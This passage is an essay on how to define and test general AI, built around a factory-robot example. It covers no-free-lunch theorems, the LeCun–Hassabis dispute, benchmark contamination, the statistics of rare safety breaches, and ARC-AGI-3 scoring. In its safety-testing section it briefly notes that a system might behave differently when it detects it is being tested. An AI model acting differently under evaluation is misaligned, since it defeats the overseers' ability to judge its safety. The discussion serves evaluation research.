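*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds. Somebody has tasted six kinds and found, say, that none was tasty. A learner must guess whether each of the other two kinds is tasty. All four possibilities fit what the learner knows. The table gives the fraction of the two answers that each guess gets wrong.

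| What is true of the two untasted kinds | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: only the first is tasty | Guess: both are tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The remaining guess, that only the second kind is tasty, also averages one half. After six disappointing bowls, a learner who expects the next to be tasty does as well on average as one who expects another disappointment. More data doesn't help as long as some kinds of bowl remain untasted.

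The average gives all four possibilities the same weight. Suppose instead that "neither is tasty" has a probability of 70% and each of the others has 10%. Guessing that neither is tasty then has an average error of 20%, compared with 80% for guessing that both are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates this with the colour of the sky. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

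The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs assumptions and that its success depends on how well they fit its surroundings, but it doesn't show that general-purpose learning fails in the actual world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which performance depends on how well the learning method is "aligned" with the real world.

People have assumptions of this kind too. Chollet cites research suggesting that people are born expecting objects to hold together, to persist when out of sight and to affect each other only by contact. He regards these expectations as the source of human learning ability, not a restriction on it. A factory machine could use the same assumptions for lamps, pumps and mousetraps, because all are solid objects.

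Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning methods take two inputs, a set of data and a model that represents the user's assumptions about the problem. Such a method can be perfectly general, and mathematicians can show that it makes good use of whichever model it receives. But the machine still depends on human labour if an engineer chooses the model, and if the machine chooses it, the way it chooses has assumptions of its own.

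### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning unless the claim specifies a family of tasks, a distribution (how likely each task is to come up), a way of measuring performance, and a limit on resources such as time, memory and computing power. Some of the nine conditions in his definition resemble clauses of the value proposition. These include adapting within a limited amount of experience, reusing earlier learning, respecting constraints, and pursuing new goals without task-specific reprogramming.

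His proof that generality is relative uses a machine that does well at one task and badly at another. Such a machine can meet a suitable standard if it only ever gets the first task, and fail the same standard if it only ever gets the second. The proof is valid, but hardly anyone would use a distribution with a single task to judge a machine's generality. It shows that the distribution can matter, but not how much it matters across the distributions a buyer would consider.

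Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system stop being an AGI. His proof doesn't support this in general. Suppose the standard allows a machine to fail at 5% of its orders, and the machine currently succeeds at all of them. If 1% of its orders become impossible for it, it still succeeds at 99% and meets the standard. His construction works only if the proportion of bad orders exceeds the allowed 5%, so a tiny change is enough only when the machine is already at that limit.

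A more modest version of his view, that "general" is a relative term, is convincing. "Waterproof" is relative too, since a watch that survives a swimming pool may fail at the bottom of the sea. The word is still meaningful because listeners assume ordinary use, but a diver should ask how deep the watch can go. Similarly, a factory owner should ask what range of tasks a machine described as general can handle.

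A buyer can specify a distribution of tasks before anyone has thought of the tasks themselves, by describing where they will come from. For example, "the orders that our customers will place next year" picks out a range of tasks, although nobody knows yet what they will be.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He had already rejected the term AGI for this reason in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

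Chess was one of his examples. Playing it well involves searching huge numbers of possible continuations, which people have too little memory to do, so he considers even the best players bad at it. Meanwhile, robots still couldn't do things that any cat can. People misjudge which tasks are hard because they judge by what is hard for them.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he called the brain general in the way a Turing machine is. With enough time, memory and data, a system with the right architecture could learn anything a computer can calculate, and he thinks brains and large AI models approximate such a system. He was also impressed that people, despite their weakness at chess, had invented it, along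 with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He granted that the brain is as general as a Turing machine in theory, but said that in practice it is very inefficient at most problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, which are rules that give an output for every input. LeCun and Hassabis were not arguing about whether AGI had arrived, and Fortune (2026) reported that a month later at Davos, Hassabis said AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

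An example shows what LeCun means by a tiny fraction. Suppose an inspector describes each pump with 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether the handle is bent, which allows about 1.1 quadrillion possible descriptions. If a rule for accepting or rejecting pumps follows no pattern, the inspector must store one bit for each description, or about 140 terabytes. Almost every possible rule is like this, so a person can learn almost none of them. But the rules customers want do follow patterns, and one such as "reject pumps that leak" takes only a few words to state.

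LeCun's argument therefore counts a vast number of failures that no customer would notice. Hassabis's standard is too lenient, because it allows unlimited time and memory. A machine that needs a thousand years to learn to build a pump might be general in his sense, but it can't do Work on Command, which includes deadlines.

### Replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three other researchers developed his side of the argument into a proposal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want researchers to stop using AGI as their goal. They propose three criteria for a useful definition:

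- It must be feasible, so that it doesn't demand something impossible.
- It must be internally consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general.
- It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system can be very good in every computable environment. They reject Chollet's as inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Their table of failed definitions includes the wording from OpenAI's Charter twice, once because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks, and once because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

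Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is intelligence that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They recommend world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of raw data without human labels, but SAI doesn't require either.

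The consistency criterion depends on a very strict meaning of "general". People see no contradiction in calling a family doctor a general practitioner although she doesn't do brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. They think the belief that people are general has led researchers to pursue the overly narrow goal of imitating people. That is a fair criticism of definitions based on human abilities, but the value proposition doesn't require machines to resemble people.

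Their main argument for specialisation is about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. The argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose a machine has 100 hours to prepare for four kinds of product. If it must learn each one separately, it can spend 25 hours on each. But if it spends 60 hours learning about screws, tubes and grippers in general, and ten more on each product, every product benefits from 70 hours of learning. A specialist that spends all 100 hours on pumps may still build better ones, but its advantage is much smaller than if the machine had learned each product separately.

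Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can do harm when they compete for space in a model or push it in conflicting directions. Their best real example is AlphaFold, which was designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. The no-free-lunch theorem adds less to this argument than they suggest. A diagram in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) compares the performance of a general-purpose classifier with that of other classifiers across all possible distributions. The theorem implies that the total is the same for each of them, so specialists have no overall advantage over generalists. A specialist does better only if the tasks that actually come up are the ones it specialises in.

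### Speed of adaptation and the value proposition

SAI and the value proposition are both about what a system can learn to do after somebody needs it, and a long list of existing skills counts for little under either. By both standards, a machine that learns to make pumps in an hour is better than one that takes a month.

They differ on how good the results must be. SAI requires a system to become better than people at any task they can do, while the factory owner may be satisfied with pumps that don't leak. SAI also has no requirements about constraints, explanations or changing jobs on command, so a system could learn extremely quickly and still finish the lamps before looking at the order for pumps.

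How quickly a machine adapts is easy to measure once testers have chosen a task, a starting point and a unit, such as hours or practice attempts. A machine secretly programmed to assemble pumps will seem to learn that task almost instantly, so testers have to ask what its developers prepared. The unit matters too, because a machine that practises on a million simulated pumps in an hour learns quickly but needs far more practice than a person would. The owner cares about the hour, but it may not include weeks that someone spent building the simulation.

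Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined. They need it to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, and they say other work can settle what counts as useful. But a system may take minutes to learn assembly jobs and years to learn negotiation, so its measured speed depends on which tasks the testers choose. Majumdar's demand for a distribution applies to SAI as much as to AGI.

Steunebrink and colleagues call the view that human intelligence isn't general "overly-static", presumably meaning that it judges people by what they can do now and ignores what they could learn. This is a good reply to Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that an ordinary educated person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. It doesn't answer their argument about Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player of all time. He has spent his life adapting to chess,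 and ordinary computers still beat him easily.

A better answer to the Carlsen example is that people can use tools. Someone who has to win a chess game for practical reasons can run a chess program, just as someone who has to multiply ten-digit numbers can use a calculator. Chollet agrees that outside resources make people more general, but says the increase is incremental and still leaves them far from universal. A practical definition should be based on whether the work gets done within the time and money available. But if the tool already does the whole job, most of the credit belongs to the people who made it.

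### What scope a practical definition can defend

The value proposition can't cover success at every possible task. Majumdar notes that a sufficiently broad class of tasks includes some that no program can do, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. A customer could also order a pump that runs forever without energy. A general machine should ideally recognise such orders as impossible, but we can't judge its intelligence by its failure to fill them.

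The scope also doesn't have to include everything people can do. Chollet recommends human tasks as the frame of reference because they are the only range researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. He also says valuing one scope over another is subjective. A factory owner may want a machine to detect faults that no person could find, and may not care whether it can raise children.

The most defensible scope is the useful work people might ask for in a stated kind of setting, with stated resources and an acceptable failure rate. For the factory, this might be any product a customer can specify, made from parts the arm can lift, with a working first example within a day in at least 95% of cases. The scope does not list individual products, and a fair test of unanticipated work would use products that neither the machine nor its developers had prepared for.

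A machine that met this standard would be flexible across assembly work, which is broad generalisation in Chollet's terms. To call it generally intelligent without qualification, its makers would need evidence from work much less like assembly, and no theorem determines how different that work must be. The clause about unconstrained environments needs a similar limit. It can reasonably require a machine to work in places nobody has simplified for it, such as an ordinary workshop with bags on the floor, but not in places as extreme as the surface of Venus.

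## Why the definition is hard to turn into a test

Suppose a factory owner will pay only for a machine that meets the standard just described, with its one-day limit and 95% success rate. To find out whether a machine meets it, somebody has to choose some products, test the machine on them, and draw a conclusion about all the others.

### Public tasks and secret tasks

If the testers publish their list of products, developers can prepare for every one, and the tasks are no longer unanticipated. This can happen without cheating, because companies train language models on text from the web, which comes to include published test questions. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new problems to match a well-known public set of school mathematics problems. Some models were up to 13% less accurate on the new problems.

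Testers can keep the tasks secret, but then outsiders can't check the test. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation for language models, publishes its methods, results and some examples, but withholds the sentences used for scoring. The paper acknowledges that independent researchers therefore can't rerun the test to replicate a score.

Outsiders have good reason to check a test for flaws, but they would struggle to do so if the test were secret. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular tests for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

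People who rely on a secret test also have to trust whoever has seen the questions. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the company Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and the two companies had agreed not to reveal their partnership until o3 came out. OpenAI had promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally. The public had to trust that OpenAI kept this promise, though none of this shows that the company broke it.

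A secret task may also stop being secret the first time anyone uses it, because testers have to send it to the developer's computers if the machine's software runs there. Under the rules of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate computer screens, testers should not run the private part of the test on an outside system unless its operator can adequately guarantee that it won't keep the private material or that it will restrict its use.

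Cruz and Aji propose keeping the tasks secret until the test is over, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does. The organisers announce the rules, such as time limits and scoring, but not the tasks or even the types of task. Developers commit to a final version of their system before they see any task. The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They run every system in the same test harness, then release the tasks and the scoring software so anyone can look for mistakes.

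This is probably the best available compromise, but each set of tasks works only once. Cruz and Aji call good tasks the scarce resource in their plan, and they would bar the people who write them from entering systems in the same round. A factory test would also need new drawings, parts and inspection methods every time. If a machine succeeds with 70% of the products one year and 80% the next, it may have improved, or the second set may have been easier. The tasks could also leak without anyone detecting it, because the hash only shows that they weren't changed.

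### From the tested products to the next order

Suppose a machine passes a sealed test with a pump, a mousetrap and a bird feeder, and its owner wants to know whether it can handle next month's orders. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, approaches this kind of problem through a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue as well as it fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. The two hypotheses give different predictions only for emeralds that are not examined before the date.

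The machine's success likewise fits two hypotheses: that it can assemble anything, and that it can assemble rigid parts that screw together. These predict different results once a customer orders something with a cloth cover, but ten more products made of rigid parts and screws would not help the owner choose between them. Reynolds makes the same point about tests of AGI. A system's success on tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning could come from general capability, or it could depend on familiar formats, short tasks and overlap with the training data, and adding subjects doesn't settle which explanation is right.

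Reynolds calls a conclusion "projectible" if the evidence justifies extending it from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. He asks testers to specify the system, the rule that decides which cases count, the working conditions, the outcome and the period for both the observed and the unobserved cases. If any of these changes, testers need separate evidence to cover the change. Some companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools retrieved documents from trusted databases. A later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found that two of the tools gave answers containing invented material to more than 17% of queries. The companies had drawn a conclusion about a whole product from a property of one component.

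The strongest evidence comes from a sample of the cases the owner cares about. She could draw products at random from last year's orders, but developers may well have anticipated those. She can't sample next year's unanticipated orders because no list of them exists yet. She could instead take delivery of the machine and test it on orders as they arrive, but that takes months and exposes her customers to the machine's failures.

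### What "general" tests contain

The problem is worse if testers choose tasks for their own convenience. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare supposedly general tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is said to contain everything in the world, and it has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

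One of their examples is GLUE, a test of "general language understanding" for AI systems. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues object that these tasks don't systematically cover the skills that understanding language requires. For instance, they don't properly test how a system handles negation. A high score on GLUE shows that a system can do those tasks, which is less than its name suggests. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

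Raji and colleagues don't think adding tasks would make a benchmark complete. They recommend testing specific, well-defined tasks and using other methods, such as analysing errors, to investigate broader abilities. Their argument is convincing against a test presented as having no limits, but weaker against a test of assembly work in one kind of factory, provided that its makers claim nothing more. They also exclude AGI from their discussion and direct their criticism at fixed datasets.

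Testers will still tend to choose products that are cheap, fit on a bench and are easy to inspect. They can counter this by listing features that might make a change difficult, such as soft materials, a vague drawing or an interruption halfway through a job, and deliberately varying them. This requires more products and covers only the difficulties the testers thought of.

Branford and Kraft report that a review of 445 tests of language models found that more than half either used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave none. The makers of slightly fewer than half gave no argument or evidence that their test measured what it was meant to measure. The 2022 value proposition would help with the definition, since it states what a system should be able to do, but someone would still have to show that machines with higher test scores later cope better with new work in real factories.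 As Reynolds points out, this requires several different machines, because a single machine has only one test score to compare with its later performance.

### Do AI abilities come as a package?

A small sample of tasks would be more informative if systems that did well at one kind of task generally did well at others. Psychologists have found this pattern in people, and it is the basis of Spearman's general factor *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person taking a battery of tests.

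Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If one combination captured all of it, a single number would determine how each model compared with the others on every test. Among 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the best combination captured 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything. After he removed the steady improvement over time, the figure was 77%.

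Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models specialised for reasoning appeared. He says four models are too few to confirm a second factor statistically. When he analysed the models from all periods together, the figure for the same four tests stayed above 90%.

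Even a strong general factor would be weak evidence of how well a system would handle unanticipated work. Krakauer notes that the models learned from overlapping data and that developers optimise for known tests, and either could make scores rise together. A correlation also doesn't show how well a system performs. Suppose three machines succeed with 90%, 80% and 70% of lamps, and with 9%, 8% and 7% of cloth covers. The correlation is perfect, but the best machine still fails with 91% of the covers.

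### Who did the adapting

A machine fails to make mousetraps in March and succeeds in June. It may have learned how, or its developers may have spent April and May writing a mousetrap program. The two results alone can't show which happened.

Developers can also improve a score by choosing among versions. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that companies tried up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing the one that scored best. This inflates results even if all the variants are equally good. If luck varies each score with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 27 will be about four points too high on average.

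Requiring developers to commit to one version in advance prevents this. But the value proposition requires the machine to learn on the job, which it can't do if it can't change at all. The testers should therefore let the machine change itself, but they should restrict what people can do to it. After the developers hand it over, either nobody may alter it or the testers must log every intervention and how long it took.

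The testers can enforce a ban on human help fairly well if they have the machine and its software on their own premises. If the software runs on the company's computers, they have to rely on the company's assurance that nobody is helping. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would rule out hidden helpers, but it might also deprive the machine of manuals and programs it could legitimately use at work. A log that begins at the handover also omits the years of preparation before it.

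### What a failure shows

Even if passing the test shows that a machine is generally intelligent, a machine that fails may be generally intelligent too. It could fail to build a mousetrap because it can't learn how, or because the spring is faulty, the drawing is ambiguous, or the test harness sends it blurred pictures.

Testers can rule out some of these explanations by having a skilled person operate the same arm using the same drawing and camera pictures. If she builds the mousetrap in an hour, the equipment was adequate. This roughly doubles the work, and a determined developer can always suggest another excuse, so the testers should decide beforehand which faults will cancel a run and count every other failure against the system.

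A counted failure is informative to a buyer whatever its cause, because a machine that repeatedly can't make a mousetrap within a day doesn't do what she wants to pay for.

### Safety breaches that are too rare to see

Suppose a machine completes 300 runs without swinging its arm into the area where people walk. If the chance of such a swing is p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses this formula and gives the first three results in the table.

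| Runs without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% |

After 300 clean runs, the breach rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a factory that changes jobs 50 times a week could expect a breach about every two weeks. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take a single machine about 340 years of continuous, clean, hour-long runs.

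*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for a given test budget, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the tests are. This limit depends on which events the testers count. If they also count every time the arm comes within 20 centimetres of the walking area, they may see enough events to measure a rate. But they then need to know how often near misses turn into injuries.

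The formula in the table also assumes that future runs will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when the machine is meant to handle new work. If the machine learns during the test, it may behave differently on run 300 than on run 1. The testers could restore it to the same state before each run, but the result would then apply only to that state, not to the machine after a month of work. A machine might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a system adopts a single strategy for tests, combining many sources of evidence can't reveal more than that strategy allows.

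*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to test for failures that nobody has listed. Testers give the system randomly chosen inputs and keep updating an upper bound on the chance that the next one will produce a failure they haven't seen before. They stop when the bound is low enough. The basic version requires all inputs to come independently from the same distribution, so its guarantee no longer applies if the usual mixture of inputs changes.

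Extra safety devices help, but testers can easily overestimate how much. Suppose a light beam fails to stop the arm 10% of the time and a pressure mat fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both devices fail 2% of the time. But a power cut might disable both, and without assuming independence, the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%. *R-BED* recommends using the whole range unless there is evidence that the failures are independent.

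### A re-tasking test for the factory

A test could combine most of these remedies. An outside panel secretly prepares 100 changes of work. Some introduce new products, and others add a constraint, replace a gripper or leave an obstacle on the floor. A few return the machine to a product it made weeks earlier, to check whether it can still make it. The panel publishes a hash of the list, and the developers hand over their machines. The changes then arrive at random times, sometimes when a product is half finished.

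A skilled crew first makes each product with the same equipment, which shows that the job is possible and gives a standard for comparison. For each machine, the testers then record the hourly output after the change, the number of breaches and near misses, and all the time people spend helping it, including people in other cities. Recovery time is how long the machine takes to reach 90% of the crew's hourly output.

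Suppose the crew makes ten pumps an hour. After the order for pumps arrives, one machine makes 0, 2, 6, 9 and 10 in the first five hours, and another makes five every hour. Their totals are similar, at 27 and 25, but the hourly figures show that the first machine learned the job, recovering to nearly the crew's rate by the fourth hour, while the second stayed at half that rate throughout.

Twenty changes would be too few to compare two machines reliably. Suppose one machine succeeded 19 times and another 16 times, for five failures in total. If the machines were equally good, there would still be about a 17% chance that the first had at most one of those five failures. With 100 changes each, a gap between 95 and 80 successes would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But at one change per working day, the test would take 20 weeks, and even a machine with no safety breaches in that time could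 have a true breach rate of almost 3%.

Testers must also decide in advance what counts as passing. Reynolds describes an imaginary law firm that will use an AI research tool only if at most 3% of its reviewed memos have serious defects. One defective memo in 200 is good enough because the upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, but two raise the bound to 3.11% and leave the result inconclusive. The firm also rejects the tool for a type of request if even one untraceable citation remains in a final memo.

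Under a similar rule, one of the factory's machines would have to succeed in at least 99 of 100 changes to confirm that it meets the owner's 95% standard. A machine that succeeded in only 95 could have a true success rate of about 90%.

### Comparing 95% with help and 80% without

Suppose machine A succeeds after 95% of changes, but engineers spend three hours helping it with each one. Machine B succeeds after 80% without help. Neither has any safety breaches.

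The value proposition doesn't determine which is better. Its clause about retraining favours B, unless A's three hours of adjustment are too few to count as retraining. A more precise comparison requires valuing successes in terms of engineers' time. If a successful change is worth v hours of an engineer's pay, A is worth 0.95v − 3 per change and B is worth 0.80v, so A is better only if v is more than 20.

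| Value of a successful change, with engineers at $100 an hour | Machine A, per change | Machine B, per change |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $650 | $800 |
| $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $5,000 | $4,450 | $4,000 |

To name a winner, the testers have to choose this value, and they should do so before they see the results. But a rule that turns every outcome into a number, chosen before the machine starts work, is a fixed score. The testers would then be judging general machines by the kind of score that Steunebrink and colleagues wanted those machines to work without depending on.

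The score has a different role here, because the machine doesn't need to know it and can take its goals from customers. The machine's developers, however, will probably want to know it. If the score gives a lot of weight to a success and very little to an engineer's hour, companies have reason to build machines like A and keep plenty of engineers available. The testers could keep the weights secret, but then outsiders couldn't object to them before the test.

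Someone must also have the authority to set the weights. Aguilera Briones argues that definitions of AGI contain hidden parameters that largely determine which systems qualify, and that a public standard should make clear who may set and revise them. One such parameter is the value of a successful change, which the maker of A would like to be $5,000 and the maker of B $1,000.

### Reporting a profile instead of a total

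The testers could publish all the measurements without naming a winner. This helps even when everyone agrees on the weights, because averaging loses useful information. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on tests that average accuracy across unrelated problems. She says 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want 99% or more.

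An average can also stay the same while the performance behind it changes. Reynolds cites a study that added irrelevant material to test questions and made 32 comparisons of models and tests. The average score typically changed by less than one percentage point because gains and losses cancelled out, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points. A software update could similarly make a machine faster with screws and slower with glue without changing its average output. If the next ten orders all needed glue, the owner would notice the slowdown.

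In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality relative to a distribution of tasks, as Majumdar does. They warn that two systems with the same average score may differ greatly if one fails at easy tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore recommend plotting success against difficulty.

They also reduce the resulting curve to a single number, which is higher when successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty. The number is hard to interpret without the curve. Their formula gives a score of about 3.5 to a machine that can do everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder. A machine that can do everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11, although it can do all the first machine's tasks and many more.

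With a profile, the testers therefore don't have to decide how many hours a success is worth, but they must still decide in advance what to measure. The 95% figure gives a simple change of colour as much weight as a completely new product. A profile also doesn't set a passing standard.

Sometimes this doesn't matter. A machine that succeeded 95% of the time without help, and was at least as good as A and B in every other respect, would be the best choice for any buyer who values success and dislikes paying engineers. To compare A and B, the testers can report that A is better for buyers who value a successful change more than 20 hours of an engineer's time. Each factory can then use its own estimate of what a successful change is worth, and revise it when its business changes.

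But an owner who chooses her figure after seeing the results can pick one that favours the machine she already likes. Reynolds would have her set the rule before she sees them. She can do that for the costs she already knows about, but an unexpected order may be worth far more or far less than the changes she had in mind when she set the rule.

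## Tests that have tried to use unfamiliar tasks

Researchers who want to test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks have mostly used games, because tests with physical objects such as pumps and mousetraps would be slow and expensive. Games cost little to copy, and testers can keep them secret until play begins.

What such a test shows depends partly on what the testers record. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson, Steunebrink and colleagues complained that most tests of intelligence measure performance at a single moment, although a general system must keep changing to deal with new situations. They wanted tests to show how fast a system learns, how much it retains, whether old knowledge helps with new tasks, and whether new learning interferes with what it already knew. A factory owner would want to know the same things about a machine that may have to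 go back to making lamps after a month of making pumps.

### Early tests with hidden games and surprises

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test in 2010. An examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the test measures adaptation across computer-generated interactive environments and suits agents of very different ability and speed.

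Because a computer produces the tasks, even the examiners don't know them beforehand, so the test depends less on which surprises they can think of. But every environment follows the generator's rules, which developers can study. For example, a generator for factory floors will never put a visitor's bag in the way unless somebody has programmed it to include bags.

In two competitions, developers knew the format of the games their programs would play but not the games themselves. In General Game Playing, a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language shortly before the match and has to play without further help. The General Video Game AI competition used simple arcade-style games, and its planning contests let programs try out moves in a simulator before making them. A good general method for searching through possible moves could therefore do well at many games without learning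 much about any of them.

The Animal-AI Olympics tested agents on tasks adapted from animal research, such as finding food behind a barrier. Developers could train their agents in the simulated arena and knew what kinds of object it might contain, but the organisers kept the tests secret. An agent had to deal with unfamiliar combinations of familiar walls, ramps and food.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, went further in its SAIL-ON programme by having outside teams introduce the novelty. For example, they could change a rule in a game that a system could already play. This is closer to the factory example because the surprise comes during familiar work. It also stops developers from testing their systems only on surprises they can easily imagine.

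The programs that took these tests predate the current generation of AI models, so their scores are out of date. The test designs are still useful, especially SAIL-ON's separation of the people who build a system from the people who devise the surprises it is tested on.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The most prominent recent test of this kind comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the Foundation's studio designed for the test. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square.

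The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply. The player has to find out what the keys do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to do it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The Foundation has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing models that run on companies' computers, where there is a small risk of a leak. Another 55 are kept under tighter security for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind.

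That difference is a response to problems with the two earlier ARC tests, which asked for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Their hidden tasks were quite similar to the public ones, so a company could have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, and train on the solutions without seeing a hidden task. The Foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colours for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

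The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, so they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 1,000 lines each, a joint solution of 1,000 lines or fewer suggests that the two games are mostly the same.

### What "human level" means in the scores

The Foundation paid members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them solved every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, but a typical person doesn't solve all of them. The rule also excluded games that nearly everyone failed, including any that machines might have solved easily.

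The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level, the Foundation takes the median number among the people who completed it. A system's score for the level is roughly

(human actions / system's actions)².

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to system actions penalises systems that try everything until something works. A system can earn a little extra for beating the human figure on a level, but can't use this to make up for levels it never finishes.

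Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. A system that solves the first three levels as efficiently as the human baseline but no others scores 40%. One that solves all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%, though many buyers would prefer it. A system could therefore score 62.7% overall by solving every game with about 26% more actions than the baseline, so the total isn't the percentage of games solved.

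Nothing happens in the games between turns, and only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system can think for an hour before each move without penalty. This makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it leaves out the deadlines that are part of Work on Command.

### Scores from launch to GPT-6 Astra

When the Foundation launched the test in March 2026, all four leading models it tested scored below 1%. The best score in the paper's April revision is 0.50%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the launch scores, with Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. At launch, the Foundation compared machines with the second-best human player, while the revision compares them with the median successful one. When scores are this close to zero, changing the scoring rule is probably enough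 to change which model comes first.

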